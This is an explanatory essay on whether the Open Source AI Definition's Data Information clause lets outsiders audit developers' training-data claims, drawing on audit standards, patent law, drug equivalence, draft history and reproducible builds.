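# Can the Open Source AI Definition's data-disclosure requirement be used to audit training-data claims?

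## What the definition asks of code and of data

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for deciding when a developer may call an artificial intelligence system open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves software licences, released version 1.0 in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must publish the finished model and all of the code that produced it. The training data can stay private if the developer publishes a detailed description of it, which the OSI calls Data Information. Version 1.0 is still current, though in November 2026 the OSI reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

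The OSI wrote the data-disclosure requirement so that other people could rebuild and change an AI system. Buyers, authors and regulators might also use the public description of the data to check developers' claims, such as that a model was not trained on pirated books, or that the developer removed medical records or paid for every news article. Whether the description is enough for such an audit depends on exactly what the definition requires developers to disclose and what the audit needs.

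### Data, code and weights

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, another program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The text is the training data. The training code is the program that runs this loop, plus the scripts that gathered the text, filtered it and split it into tokens.

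Each passage of training text shifts a great many of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and later passages shift the same weights again, so the finished file contains no record of sources, dates or permissions. If a model repeats a passage word for word, a reader has good reason to think that some copy of it was in the data. Failure to repeat a passage is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that even people who deliberately try to extract training text recover only part of it. Other facts, such as whether the people in the data consented, leave no trace in the weights at all, so nobody can learn them by questioning the model.

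People often use "open" for models whose developers have released the weights and little else. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on a training run that outsiders can audit, sorts models into closed models, which customers can use only through an interface; open-weight models, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download; and open-source models, whose training process is also public. Users of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, but they cannot know what biases the original data put into it. Some open-weight developers name their sources, but *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) notes that naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, does not reveal which pages a developer selected or what it did to them.

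Access to the data allows a different sort of study. The OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

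### What a developer must release

The OSI started from free software, whose advocates hold that users should be free to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Users need more than permission to study and modify a program, since few people can usefully edit its compiled form, a string of machine instructions. The Open Source Definition therefore requires the source code, as the "preferred form" in which a programmer would modify the program. The OSI writes in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that when it began its work on AI, nobody clearly knew what the preferred form of an AI system was. It put the question to a public drafting process, which had more than 100 participants from 27 countries according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

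The definition requires a developer to supply parameters, code and Data Information. Parameters are the weights and other settings of the finished model. The OSI gives checkpoints as a further example but does not require them. Code is the complete source code for training and running the system. Data Information is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. All three are required whether the developer calls its release a system, a model or a set of weights, so a weights file alone does not qualify.

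The definition sets a strict standard for code, which must amount to "the full specification of how the data was processed and filtered", and of how the training was done. The OSI's examples include filtering scripts, training settings, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the code for validation and testing, and the model's architecture. This goes further than the rule for ordinary software, where a developer need not publish the compiler that turned source code into a working program. The OSI justifies the difference by saying that compilers are standard tools but training code is not, so nobody could repeat the work without the developer's version.

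The definition requires developers to publish their code but only to describe their training data. A skeptic can check the code by reading and running it, but at first has only the developer's word that the description of the data is accurate.

A checker can compare the data description with the published code where the two overlap. If the description states that the developer discarded every document shorter than fifty words, the filtering script should contain that threshold, and a different number would mean that the description or the script is wrong. But the script doesn't show what data it processed. A filter for removing medical records looks the same whether a million records went through it or none. Publishing the script also doesn't prove that the developer ran this version and no other.

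The data requirement is still strict. In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, University of Geneva legal scholars Benhamou and Reymond (2025) call it "rather expansive" because it covers how the developer processed the data and has no exception for trade secrets. They judge it stricter than the public summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The requirement also allows no partial compliance, because the OSI treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or misses.

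### Why the data itself can stay private

Most of the OSI's reasons are legal. Patients may let researchers train a medical system on their records without agreeing to have those records published. European copyright law lets developers mine protected text for training but gives them no right to redistribute it. National laws also differ on what is protected, so a developer may be confident that a work is in the public domain at home but unable to promise a user abroad that it is in the public domain there. The OSI adds that much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections, which fit badly with open licensing.

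In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a defence of an earlier draft, the OSI described cases where requiring the dataset would cause problems. The Pile, an open dataset used to train the Pythia models, was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. The OSI asked whether such a requirement would make Pythia open source only in Japan, whether Pythia would have stopped being open source the day the Pile was taken down, and what would then happen to applications built on it. In federated learning, the data stays on many separate devices and the model learns from each in turn, so the developer has no central dataset to publish.

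Proprietary developers train on whatever they can lawfully or quietly use. The OSI also made the practical argument that allowing open developers to train only on data they can republish would confine them to a tiny niche. Its volunteers had rated training and data-processing code as more useful than the data for modifying a system. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy respond that an equivalent dataset is not the original one.

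In defending the draft, the OSI wrote that proprietary systems were probably trained on the same questionable material as the Pile, but that proving this is far harder and more expensive, which discourages developers from being open about their sources. Data Information leaves that deterrent in place. A developer doesn't have to hand over a legally doubtful dataset but must still name it, which tells potential claimants where to look. A developer who used such data therefore has a motive to leave the riskiest source off the list.

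### Four classes of data

A developer's obligations depend on the legal status of each part of its training data. The OSI's FAQ divides this data into four classes. The table compares what the OSI asks for in the FAQ with the text of the definition.

| Class | What it covers | What the OSI's answers ask for | What the definition's text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and pass on | The data itself | A description and, for publicly available data, a listing with where to get it |
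| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to get it | A description, and a listing with where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, if need be for a fee | Full details of where to get it | A description, and a listing with where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer has an explainable reason to withhold, such as personal information | A detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected it | A complete description |

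The two columns differ in the first row. According to the answers, a developer "must" share open data, but the definition contains no such duty. Other summaries are closer to the answers. Slides that the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, put online in January 2025 list the actual dataset as required "when allowed". Under the OSI's 2025 conference report, the definition requires the complete training data unless distribution is impossible. In September 2026, however, the OSI described the requirement as either the data or a detailed account of it, with no condition on which to provide.

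An auditor would have to decide which of these to apply. The choice matters because a developer can meet the definition's text by linking to a public website, but an auditor who follows the link six months later may find nothing, or pages that differ from those the model learned from. A stored copy would avoid this problem. The OSI concedes that public data can degrade as links disappear, and it looks to the communities involved to develop standards for preventing this.

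The last row, on unshareable data, is harder for an auditor to check than the other three. The OSI wants this data described well enough that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That test is useful to someone building a similar system, but it does not show whether the original developer told the truth about the original patients, since the hospital could succeed even if the description was wrong about where the original records came from. An outsider also cannot confirm that the data is unshareable without seeing it.

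### The parts of an audit

People use "audit" for almost any critical inspection, but accountants have a narrower idea of what checking someone else's statement requires. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set out its standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard describes an engagement in which a practitioner gathers enough appropriate evidence to express a conclusion about how a subject measures up against criteria, or benchmarks. A misstatement is any difference, including an omission, between what the statement reports and what properly applying the criteria would have produced.

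From this and related work one can draw five parts that any audit of a training-data claim would need.

- A fixed claim. "We trained only on licensed news" is too loose. Which version of the model does it cover, and does it include the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into an assistant? Did the licence have to be in force on the day of training?
- A criterion, meaning a rule for what would make the claim right or wrong.
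- Evidence that the auditor can actually obtain, such as licence contracts or the logs of the training run.
- A procedure that two competent auditors would carry out in much the same way.
- A verdict.

The criterion and the procedure depend on each other. The accountants' body ICAEW says in its guidance that a reliable criterion lets similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results, and that vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. It adds that a legal rule is probably too vague for an auditor to use by itself if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it.

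The most useful recent treatment of evidence and verdicts is *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026). It concerns the actions of AI agents, but its structure comes from general audit practice and carries over easily to claims about training data. The paper holds that nobody can check a claim until it specifies a policy, a scope, a decision rule and the records that would settle it, including who writes those records. It allows three verdicts. One authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every case. The claim is supported only if every case conforms and the auditor has evidence that the records cover every case. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

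In the news example, a single unlicensed article in a genuine training log would disprove the claim. To confirm it, an auditor would need to find only licensed articles and know that the log was complete. Under the OSAID, the developer writes the Data Information and does not have to keep a log of what the training run consumed or show one to anyone. The OSI reviews legal documents but does not assess individual AI systems, so it would not audit the claim.

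*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets an even stricter standard. It counts only rigorous third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information as auditing, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. The paper concerns the safety and security of the most advanced systems, but its argument applies at least as well to training data, because the OSI allows developers to withhold data for much the same reason. By this standard, an outsider with only the published Data Information can do useful preparatory work but cannot complete an audit.

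### Presence, sufficiency and truth

A disclosure can be checked for presence, detail and truth, and it can pass one check while failing another. If a developer describes its training data only as "text from the web", the disclosure is present and very likely true, but far too vague to test any claim. Another developer might publish a table of four hundred sources with dates, sizes and filtering rules, but invent a quarter of the entries. A reader who scores documents for detail would rank the second developer well above the first, even though its disclosure is false.

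Shen and colleagues make a related distinction in their study of data-transparency laws. They use "specification gap" for the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the disclosures it requires, and "enforcement gap" for the difference between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring they disclose it accurately. Better drafting can narrow the specification gap, but narrowing the enforcement gap requires someone with access to the data and a reason to check it. Islam and Zaman scored the documentation of 41 language-model releases and state that they did not inspect the underlying training data. This kind of document audit can establish whether information was disclosed and, with a good enough criterion, whether the disclosure is sufficient, but not whether it is accurate.

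The truth of a disclosure has two parts, accuracy and completeness. Suppose a developer lists 10 sources but used only 9 of them, because it planned to include the tenth and then dropped it. It also used 3 sources that it did not list, so it used 12 in all. Accuracy is the share of the listed data that the developer used, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Completeness is the share of the data used that appears on the list, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Technical papers call these precision and recall.

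The completeness of a disclosure depends on whether it is measured by sources or by tokens. If a developer lists nine of its twelve sources, the disclosure is 75% complete by number of sources. But if those nine supplied only 600 billion of the 1 trillion training tokens, it is 60% complete by volume. An auditor has to fix the unit before starting, or the developer can choose the one that gives the higher figure.

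Accuracy is easier to investigate than completeness because the sources to check are on the list. An auditor can take the ten listed sources one at a time and look for signs that the model learned from each. The auditor has no names for the three missing sources, and Shen and colleagues conclude that completeness is very difficult to verify without already knowing which data to test for. Yet many of the claims that outsiders care about most are claims of completeness. For example, a developer that says it used no pirated books is saying that there are none among the sources it left off the list.

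## Whether the wording can be checked

The OSI's Data Information clause requires information "sufficiently detailed" for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system". This information must include "the complete description of all data used for training", a list of the publicly available data, and a list of the data that others can get from third parties, including for a fee. Both lists must include where to obtain the data. For each of these phrases, an auditor needs to know what evidence would show that a developer had complied, and whether a second auditor with the same evidence would reach the same answer.

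### One model, four sources

Suppose a company trains a medical language model with 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Of these, 5 billion come from an encyclopedia dump (a downloadable copy of every article on one date), 300 billion from a web crawl, 40 billion from a paid archive of medical journals, and 5 billion from hospital notes. The company could describe each source weakly or strongly.

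| Source | Weak disclosure | Strong disclosure | What an outsider can do with the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia dump | "Wikipedia" | English edition, copy of 1 March 2026, with file name, download address and hash; no talk pages | Download the file and compare hashes |
| Web crawl | "Publicly available web pages" | Three named monthly snapshots of Common Crawl; the filters for language, quality and medical content, with thresholds; a token count for each website kept | Run the published filters on the snapshots and compare the counts |
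| Journal archive | "Licensed scientific literature" | Publisher and product; identifiers of 5 million articles from 1995 to 2024; date of the licence; where to buy access | Ask the publisher whether it sold the licence, and when |
| Hospital notes | "De-identified clinical data from partners" | Three named hospitals; 10 million notes from 2012 to 2023, by type and department; patients' ages and sexes; legal basis for access; method for removing names | Ask the hospitals |

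The four weak entries fail to different degrees. A builder given only "Wikipedia" can download this month's copy and probably get much the same model, so the entry may be detailed enough for the definition's purpose. But nobody can use it to check whether the model learned from an article on a vaccine before or after editors corrected it. "Publicly available web pages" fails on any reading, because it covers most of the training text and a builder can't tell which pages to collect. The journal entry fails because it doesn't identify a seller. Auditors might disagree about the hospital entry. One could argue that a hospital's data team can start from its own notes, and another that the team wouldn't know whether to use nurses' observations or discharge letters.

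Most auditors would pass all four strong entries, but the company volunteered several of the details that make them checkable. The definition doesn't mention hashes, token counts, article identifiers or licence dates, and a developer could argue that it had described the "scope and characteristics" of its data without them.

### "Sufficiently detailed"

A requirement to disclose enough detail has no definite meaning until someone specifies who the reader is and what that reader must be able to do with the disclosure. The evidence for compliance would be a system rebuilt from the disclosure or, with less effort, an expert's opinion that someone could rebuild it. Experts with different readers in mind will give different opinions.

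The European Union's AI Act also requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content. In the OSI's forum thread on draft 0.0.9, a researcher who had followed the drafting complained that the OSI was repeating this phrase instead of taking a position on what counts as sufficient. The researcher had warned in an earlier paper that corporate lobbyists would focus on a single point like this one.

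The test of purpose is also better suited to the details that builders want. Someone building a second medical model needs the mix of sources, the format of the notes and the filter thresholds. Patient consent doesn't affect how the model turns out, but it is the main thing an auditor of a consent claim wants to know about. The definition covers consent through the list of contents, which includes provenance and how the developer obtained the data, so an auditor does better to start from the list than from the test.

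### "Skilled person"

Patent law has used the standard of a skilled person for much longer. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for teaching the public how the invention works. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires a disclosure "sufficiently clear and complete" for a person skilled in the art to carry out the invention, and United States law has a similar rule. Patent offices and courts have described this imaginary person in detail. The European Patent Office defines the person as an ordinary practitioner in the relevant field, with average ability, the common knowledge of the field on a given date and the usual means for routine work. The skilled person can be a team in fields where people normally work in teams.

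Courts have also ruled on how much effort this reader may have to spend. In *In re Wands* (1988), a US appeals court listed eight factors for deciding whether an invention takes "undue experimentation", including the guidance in the patent, the presence of working examples and the predictability of the field. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held claims to a whole class of antibodies invalid because scientists using the patents would have had to find most of the antibodies by trial and error. Lawyers still dispute such cases, but they can argue from published decisions, and a court decides who is right.

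The OSI offers much less. Its FAQ defines a skilled person in one sentence, as anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for a certain duty, and links to Wikipedia. For the medical model, that could describe a machine-learning engineer with no access to patients or a hospital data team with millions of notes on its own servers. The same hospital entry could be enough for the team and useless to the engineer. Two auditors who agreed in advance on a field, a level of training and a set of resources would often reach the same answer, but they would have to write that standard themselves.

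Even with a better definition of the skilled person, patent law's disclosure rule would test what readers can learn from a patent, not whether the experiments it describes took place. US practice lets inventors describe experiments they never ran, provided they don't present them as results, and readers can still learn from these examples. A separate rule lets US courts refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the patent office about something material. The OSAID has a counterpart to the disclosure rule but none to the rule against deceit.

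### "Substantially equivalent system"

Any two separately trained language models differ in some way, so an auditor must know which differences matter. The definition does not specify what to measure, how far the results may differ, or how much money, time and computing the builder may spend. The researcher in the forum thread called the test "unspecific and hard to verify" for this reason, and asked how much leeway "substantially" allows.

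Drug regulators have solved a similar problem by setting numerical limits. Before selling a generic medicine, a manufacturer must usually show that the body absorbs it much like the original. Researchers measure both drugs in volunteers' blood, and regulators accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages lies between 80% and 125%.

An auditor could treat the medical model in the same way. Say the original answers 70.0% of a set of exam questions correctly. Builders train three copies from the disclosure, each with a different random starting point, and the copies score 68.9%, 69.6% and 70.4%. On average they fall 0.37 points short. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is

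average difference ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of copies (3), s is the standard deviation of their scores (0.75) and t is a multiplier that statisticians look up for small samples (2.92). The interval runs from −1.6 to +0.9 points. If the auditor has set a tolerance of 2 points either way, the copies count as equivalent. With a tolerance of 1 point, the auditor hasn't shown that they are. Nothing in the definition favours 2 over 1. The calculation also treats the original's score as exact, although a second run of the original training would have scored a little differently too, and only the company has the data to measure by how much.

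Running the test also takes money. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 1.5 × 10²² operations for this model. One Nvidia H100 chip would need roughly 10,000 hours, at a rental cost in the tens of thousands of dollars. A university could afford to train three copies, but it might not be able to afford the journal archive, and the hospital notes aren't for sale. For the largest models, almost no one could afford even the computing. Since the definition requires only that a skilled person "can" build the system, a developer doesn't have to show that anybody has.

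An exam score may also be the wrong metric, because a copy trained on other hospitals' notes could match the original's score and still repeat the names of different patients. To test a training-data claim, the auditor would need a measure that changes depending on which sources the model was trained on.

In the discussion after the OSI announced draft 0.0.9, one participant proposed a much more precise standard. A developer would have to publish enough, including every random value used in training, for a skilled person to "recreate an exact copy" from the same data. Any difference between the copy and the original would then count as a failure. Another participant asked whether an exact copy was possible even with the complete data. The proposal would have disqualified the medical model anyway, because outsiders can't get its hospital notes.

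### "Complete description of all data"

The word "all" is the most useful part of the clause for an auditor, because a single undisclosed source is enough to prove the disclosure false. Any two auditors with the company's purchase records would agree that a fourth hospital was missing from the list. But the definition gives outsiders no right to see those records.

"Complete" is less clear, because it could mean that the description covers every source or that it covers each source exhaustively. The definition lists the topics (provenance, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, labelling, processing and filtering) but doesn't specify whether to itemise the data by source, website or page. The company might describe its web crawl as one source, three monthly snapshots, 2 million websites or 400 million pages, and each description would be complete at its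 own level. A writer who wants to know whether the model learned from her blog needs the list of pages.

The strict rule on code can make up for this with the web crawl, but not with the hospital notes. If the company names the crawl snapshots and publishes every filter, an outsider can rerun the filters to regenerate the list of pages, as long as the snapshots stay online and the filters give the same result each time. This gets the outsider much closer to the real data than any prose description could.

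The phrase "used for training" also has a loophole. Suppose the company had another language model paraphrase the hospital notes, then trained only on the paraphrases. It could list the paraphrases as synthetic data (machine-generated text) and leave out the notes. The researcher on the OSI forum warned that developers could hide their true sources this way. A careful auditor would treat the notes as part of the paraphrases' provenance, which the definition covers, but the company's lawyer could reply that it never trained on the notes themselves.

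### The two listings

The listings are the easiest part of the clause to check. An auditor can see whether a list exists, whether each entry has an address and whether the address leads to the data. Two auditors who looked on the same day would nearly always agree.

People checking a disclosure might disagree about whether an entry belongs on the list of publicly available data or the list of data obtainable from third parties. Some datasets, for example, are free to download, but only after a researcher registers and promises not to use them commercially. This disagreement matters little, since the developer has to list the data either way. A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't specify when data must be publicly available to count. A news site may be open when the crawler visits and behind a paywall when the company releases its model. The definition also doesn't specify who must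 be able to obtain data for it to count as "obtainable". A publisher might sell its archive to hospitals but refuse anyone who wants to train a model on it, in which case the company's competitors can't obtain what the company did.

An auditor can also use the third-party listing to find someone outside the company to ask. The journal publisher has its own contracts and invoices, which the company can't alter. If the publisher is free to talk, it can confirm that it sold the archive, when it did so, and whether the licence covered training. It can't confirm that the articles went into the model. And if the company used a second publisher's archive without listing it, the auditor has no reason to contact that publisher.

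### How the drafts changed

The OSI arrived at this wording in stages during 2024.

| Version | Test of purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.7.1 | Sufficient detail on "how the system was trained", with no skilled person | Topics that a developer "may" include under the text, though the checklist requires nearly all of them; datasets optional |
| 0.0.8 | A skilled person can recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data" | The same topics, as examples in the text and requirements in the checklist; datasets optional |
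| 0.0.9 | As in 0.0.8 | In the checklist, at least one of four: datasets, research paper, technical report, data card |
| 1.0-RC1 | A skilled person can build an equivalent system; no mention of "same or similar data" | A compulsory "detailed description of all data" and the two listings |
| 1.0-RC2 and 1.0 | As in RC1 | A "complete" description, which covers "processing and filtering" where RC1 had "cleaning" |

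Most of these changes help an auditor. The text of the OSI's draft 0.0.7.1 listed the topics a developer "may" include, and only the attached checklist required them. The first release candidate, *The Open Source AI Definition – 1.0-RC1*, required them in the definition itself. In the forum post *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*, the OSI credited the change from "detailed" to "complete" to comments by Manset of the International Telecommunication Union and Huang of Samsung.

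The loss of "same or similar data" is harder to judge. In the OSI's draft 0.0.8, those words determined what data a rebuilder could use. When the OSI defended that draft, it compared Data Information to a recipe that lists every ingredient, where the cook bought it and how to prepare the dish. It expected builders to replace illegal or unavailable data with something similar. Version 1.0 doesn't mention substitutes. It must allow them for the hospital notes, or no model with private data could qualify. For the journals, one auditor could insist on the listed articles while another accepted a rival publisher's. Some readers haven't noticed the change. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, published in 2026, still gives "the same or similar data" as part of the OSAID's requirement.

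### Definition, FAQ and checklist

The drafts also show how the definition came to lack the FAQ's duty to share open data. The OSI called training data "a benefit, not a requirement" when it released draft 0.0.9. A little over a month later, in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, it acknowledged that it had not made clear that "if you can share the data you must", and promised to seek better wording for the next candidate. Neither that candidate, *The Open Source AI Definition – 1.0-RC2*, nor the final version 1.0 contains such a duty. In its FAQ, the OSI also counts "all legally shareable data" among the things people need to modify an AI system.

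For the medical company, the affected source is the encyclopedia, because its licence lets anyone redistribute the text. The company can satisfy the definition by giving a download address, but if the encyclopedia later deletes its old dumps, an auditor will have text to examine only if the company followed the FAQ.

Outside readers have split in the same way. BigDATAwire (2024) reported at the launch that developers needn't make their training data available, while ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* reported that they must share and disclose it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) also says the definition doesn't mandate the release of full training data, but the glossary of *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) counts the training datasets as part of what the definition covers. Between the two, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence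 to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes a duty to release data "when possible". It also says Olmo 2 and Google's T5 would not conform, although the OSI's volunteers had passed T5 and an earlier Olmo. The paper's sentence about these models may just be badly worded. Still, these readers disagreed about what the rule is before anyone had applied it to a disclosure.

The OSI's official checklist doesn't settle the matter, and the OSI warns that it is "not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI". Every component it lists for code and for the model is compulsory. For data, it lists datasets, a research paper, a technical report and a data card (a short structured description of a dataset), but it doesn't specify which of these a developer must publish and refers the reader back to the definition. The OSI's checklist for draft 0.0.9 required "at least one" of the four. Two auditors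 could have applied that rule identically, but it was very weak, since a research paper with one vague paragraph on data would have satisfied it.

In the final checklist, the OSI says that a developer who releases the datasets should satisfy the data requirements. If the datasets aren't released, the reviewer has to "extrapolate" from the other documents, a problem the OSI lists as needing further research. So the checklist lists the documents an auditor should look for and the legal terms they need, but sets no threshold for their contents. It is also too lenient about released datasets to serve as an audit, since the medical company could publish all 10 million hospital notes without revealing anything about how it got them.

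### A false disclosure that fits the wording

Suppose the company copied the 5 million journal articles from a pirate library and paid nobody, but says in its Data Information that they came from the publisher's archive, where the same articles are on sale. Its entry matches the strong one in the table but omits the date of the licence, which the definition doesn't mention.

As far as a reader can tell, the entry meets every phrase of the clause. The description is detailed and covers every topic, and the address works. A skilled person can buy the archive, and because the text is the same, a model trained on it will match the original as closely as an honest rebuild would. The company has arguably broken the definition, because a false account of provenance doesn't disclose the provenance, but no auditor could find the breach by comparing the Data Information with the clause. The auditor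 would have to ask the publisher, and the company could prepare for that by buying a licence after training had finished.

The company would be even less likely to be caught lying about the hospital notes. It might write that three hospitals supplied the notes with the patients' consent, when it had bought them from a data broker and nobody had asked the patients. Another hospital could build an equivalent model from its own notes without learning about the broker.

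Rebuilding a system can't expose a lie about how its developer got the training data, as an example from the OSI shows. A developer trains a system on posts licensed directly from Reddit. The OSI explained that under draft 0.0.8, the system would qualify if someone else could recreate an equivalent one using Reddit posts from Common Crawl. The OSI wanted the test to work when the person rebuilding the system gets the text from another source, but such a test gives the same result whether the original developer licensed the text or pirated it.

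### The case for auditing from the clause

Someone could still argue that the clause is good enough to audit from, because it makes certain topics compulsory. An auditor who finds no account of labelling in the medical company's disclosure can record the omission without any theory of equivalence. The definition sets no unit, so a developer can cover each topic as coarsely as it likes. An auditor can repair this weakness by announcing a unit, such as one row per version of each dataset, and reporting against it, so long as readers understand that the unit is the auditor's own.

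The argument also depends on competent reviewers agreeing, and there is little evidence that they do. In 2024 volunteers reviewed 13 AI systems for the OSI. According to the OSI's final report, most couldn't finish or reach a conclusion because they had trouble finding the necessary documents. They worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, which were looser than the final text, so reviewers of version 1.0 might do better. But the exercise wasn't designed to measure agreement between independent reviewers. Three of the four people who reviewed Pythia came from EleutherAI, which made it, and LLM360 certified its own models. The published results do look sensible at the extremes, with Pythia and Olmo passing and Grok and Llama 2 failing. Two auditors would be most likely to differ on disclosures between those extremes.

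Rebuilding a model from the disclosed description of its data could expose some lies. If the medical company had invented its web filters, or claimed that hospital notes made up half of its data, a rebuilt model would probably behave differently from the original. Even then, the auditor couldn't be sure of the cause, since a missing detail or random variation in training could also explain the mismatch. Lies about permission and consent wouldn't change the rebuilt model, and lies about small sources would barely change it. For example, 350 million tokens of pirated textbooks would be 0.1% of the training text, and a model rebuilt without them would probably score about the same.

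Outsiders can also contradict what a developer lists. Archives keep dated copies and publishers keep contracts, so a false entry is easier to catch if it is precise. Precise entries can also expose a developer to lawsuits when they are true, which gives developers a reason to be vague. In the forum thread on the second release candidate, one commenter wrote that publishing details of training data currently meant volunteering "to litigate a precedent" in the EU and the United States. In another thread, *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?*, a participant expected developers who withhold data to document "the absolute minimum required".

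Finally, for the argument to hold, someone has to decide whether a system complies. The post that opened that thread compared the clause's three main phrases to contract language, but noted that contracts have a judge to rule on them. It also pointed out that the OSI reviews a licence once and many projects then use it, whereas someone would have to apply the OSAID afresh to every system. Another participant replied that the community has always contested false claims to be open source, and that AI systems should be no different. Community challenges work for an unpublished filter or a dead link, which anyone can point out, but not for consent at a hospital.

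According to Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, the OSI has largely avoided the question of who would certify systems. The OSI did promise in its final report to give evaluators guidance on interpreting the wording, and it scheduled a meeting for October 2026 to shape how the definition is applied in practice. Such guidance could specify what unit descriptions should use, how closely a rebuilt system must match the original to count as equivalent, and who counts as a skilled person. An auditor would still need the consent forms and purchase records to check the medical company's account of its hospital notes.

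## How open-source licensing is checked

The OSI approves licence texts and leaves others to check whether a particular program is what its developer says it is. According to its FAQ, it will handle AI systems the same way. This works fairly well for software because outsiders can examine the licence, the source code and, with some effort, the compiled program.

### From the licence to the courts

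A developer who calls a program open source is claiming that its licence grants the freedoms the Open Source Definition requires and that its source code is available. A reader can check the licence in minutes by finding the licence file and looking for its text on the OSI's list of approved licences, because the OSI has already compared the common licences with the Definition.

Checking the code takes longer, since a large program can contain thousands of files by hundreds of authors. Companies use scanners, which compare the wording in each file with a library of known licences and label the file with a standard short name called an SPDX identifier, such as MIT or GPL-3.0-only. A scanner will catch a project that advertises the MIT licence but includes a folder whose licence forbids commercial use. It will miss copied code if someone deleted the licence notice, but other tools can match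 that code against public code. Outsiders cannot use this method to catch an AI developer who lies about where private data came from, because they do not have the data to match.

Copyright holders can also sue. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied files from a free model-railway program without including the credits its licence required. A US appeals court held that breaking such conditions can infringe copyright, which usually gives an author stronger remedies than breach of contract does. Charities also take up cases, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects, has been raising money to act on what it describes as violations of the AGPLv3 licence by Bambu Lab, a 3D-printer maker.

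These lawsuits depend on someone else owning the code. A developer who wrote an entire program can falsely call it open source without breaching any licence. An AI developer that publishes a false data description is in much the same position, because it wrote the code and trained the weights itself, and the OSAID isn't a contract. A publisher could sue the AI developer for copying articles without permission, but would first have to discover the copying, which the false description conceals.

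The OSI has little power to stop misuse of the term "open source". Kühn (2024) notes in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the OSI failed to trademark the term early on and so can't stop Meta from using it for its Llama models. Maffulli (2025), then the OSI's executive director, says in his slides *Open Source and AI* that the organization does enforce narrower marks, such as "Open Source Approved License". A regulator might treat a false open-source label as deceptive advertising, but it would need evidence that the label was false.

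### A reproducible build, step by step

Most people install a program as a compiled file, or binary, and trust that it came from the published source. Some licences try to guarantee that it did. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a binary to supply all the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify it, including the scripts that control compilation. But an attacker who breaks into the publisher's build server can insert a password stealer during compilation without changing the published source, so someone who reads only the source won't find it.

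Programmers developed reproducible builds to catch this kind of tampering. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* defines a reproducible build as one where anyone who uses the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, has worked on this for years, as have the makers of the Tails and NixOS systems. The table shows the procedure for a program and then for a model whose developer has described its data without releasing it.

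| Step | Program | Model with described data |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the inputs | The publisher releases one version of the source code and its hash | The developer can do this for the code, but outsiders can't compute the hash of data they don't have |
| Record the tools | The publisher lists the compiler, libraries and settings | The OSAID requires the training code and settings, though it doesn't mention the hardware |
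| Remove chance differences | The publisher fixes the dates and file order that a compiler would otherwise copy from the machine | The developer can publish the random values it used, but they shuffle data that outsiders lack |
| Rebuild | An outsider compiles the same source on another machine | No counterpart: the outsider has to substitute other data |
| Compare | The outsider checks whether the two binaries have the same hash | No counterpart: other data gives other weights, so the hashes will differ even if the developer was honest |
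| Explain a mismatch | The outsider compares the two files and finds the bytes that differ | No counterpart: the substitute data could account for any difference |

If an outsider rebuilds a program from its published source and the hash matches that of the distributed binary, the outsider knows that the binary came from that source, unless an attacker tampered with the tools both parties used. Few users rebuild programs themselves, so Debian runs public test servers that do this and publish the results. A different result from even one honest rebuilder is enough to start an investigation.

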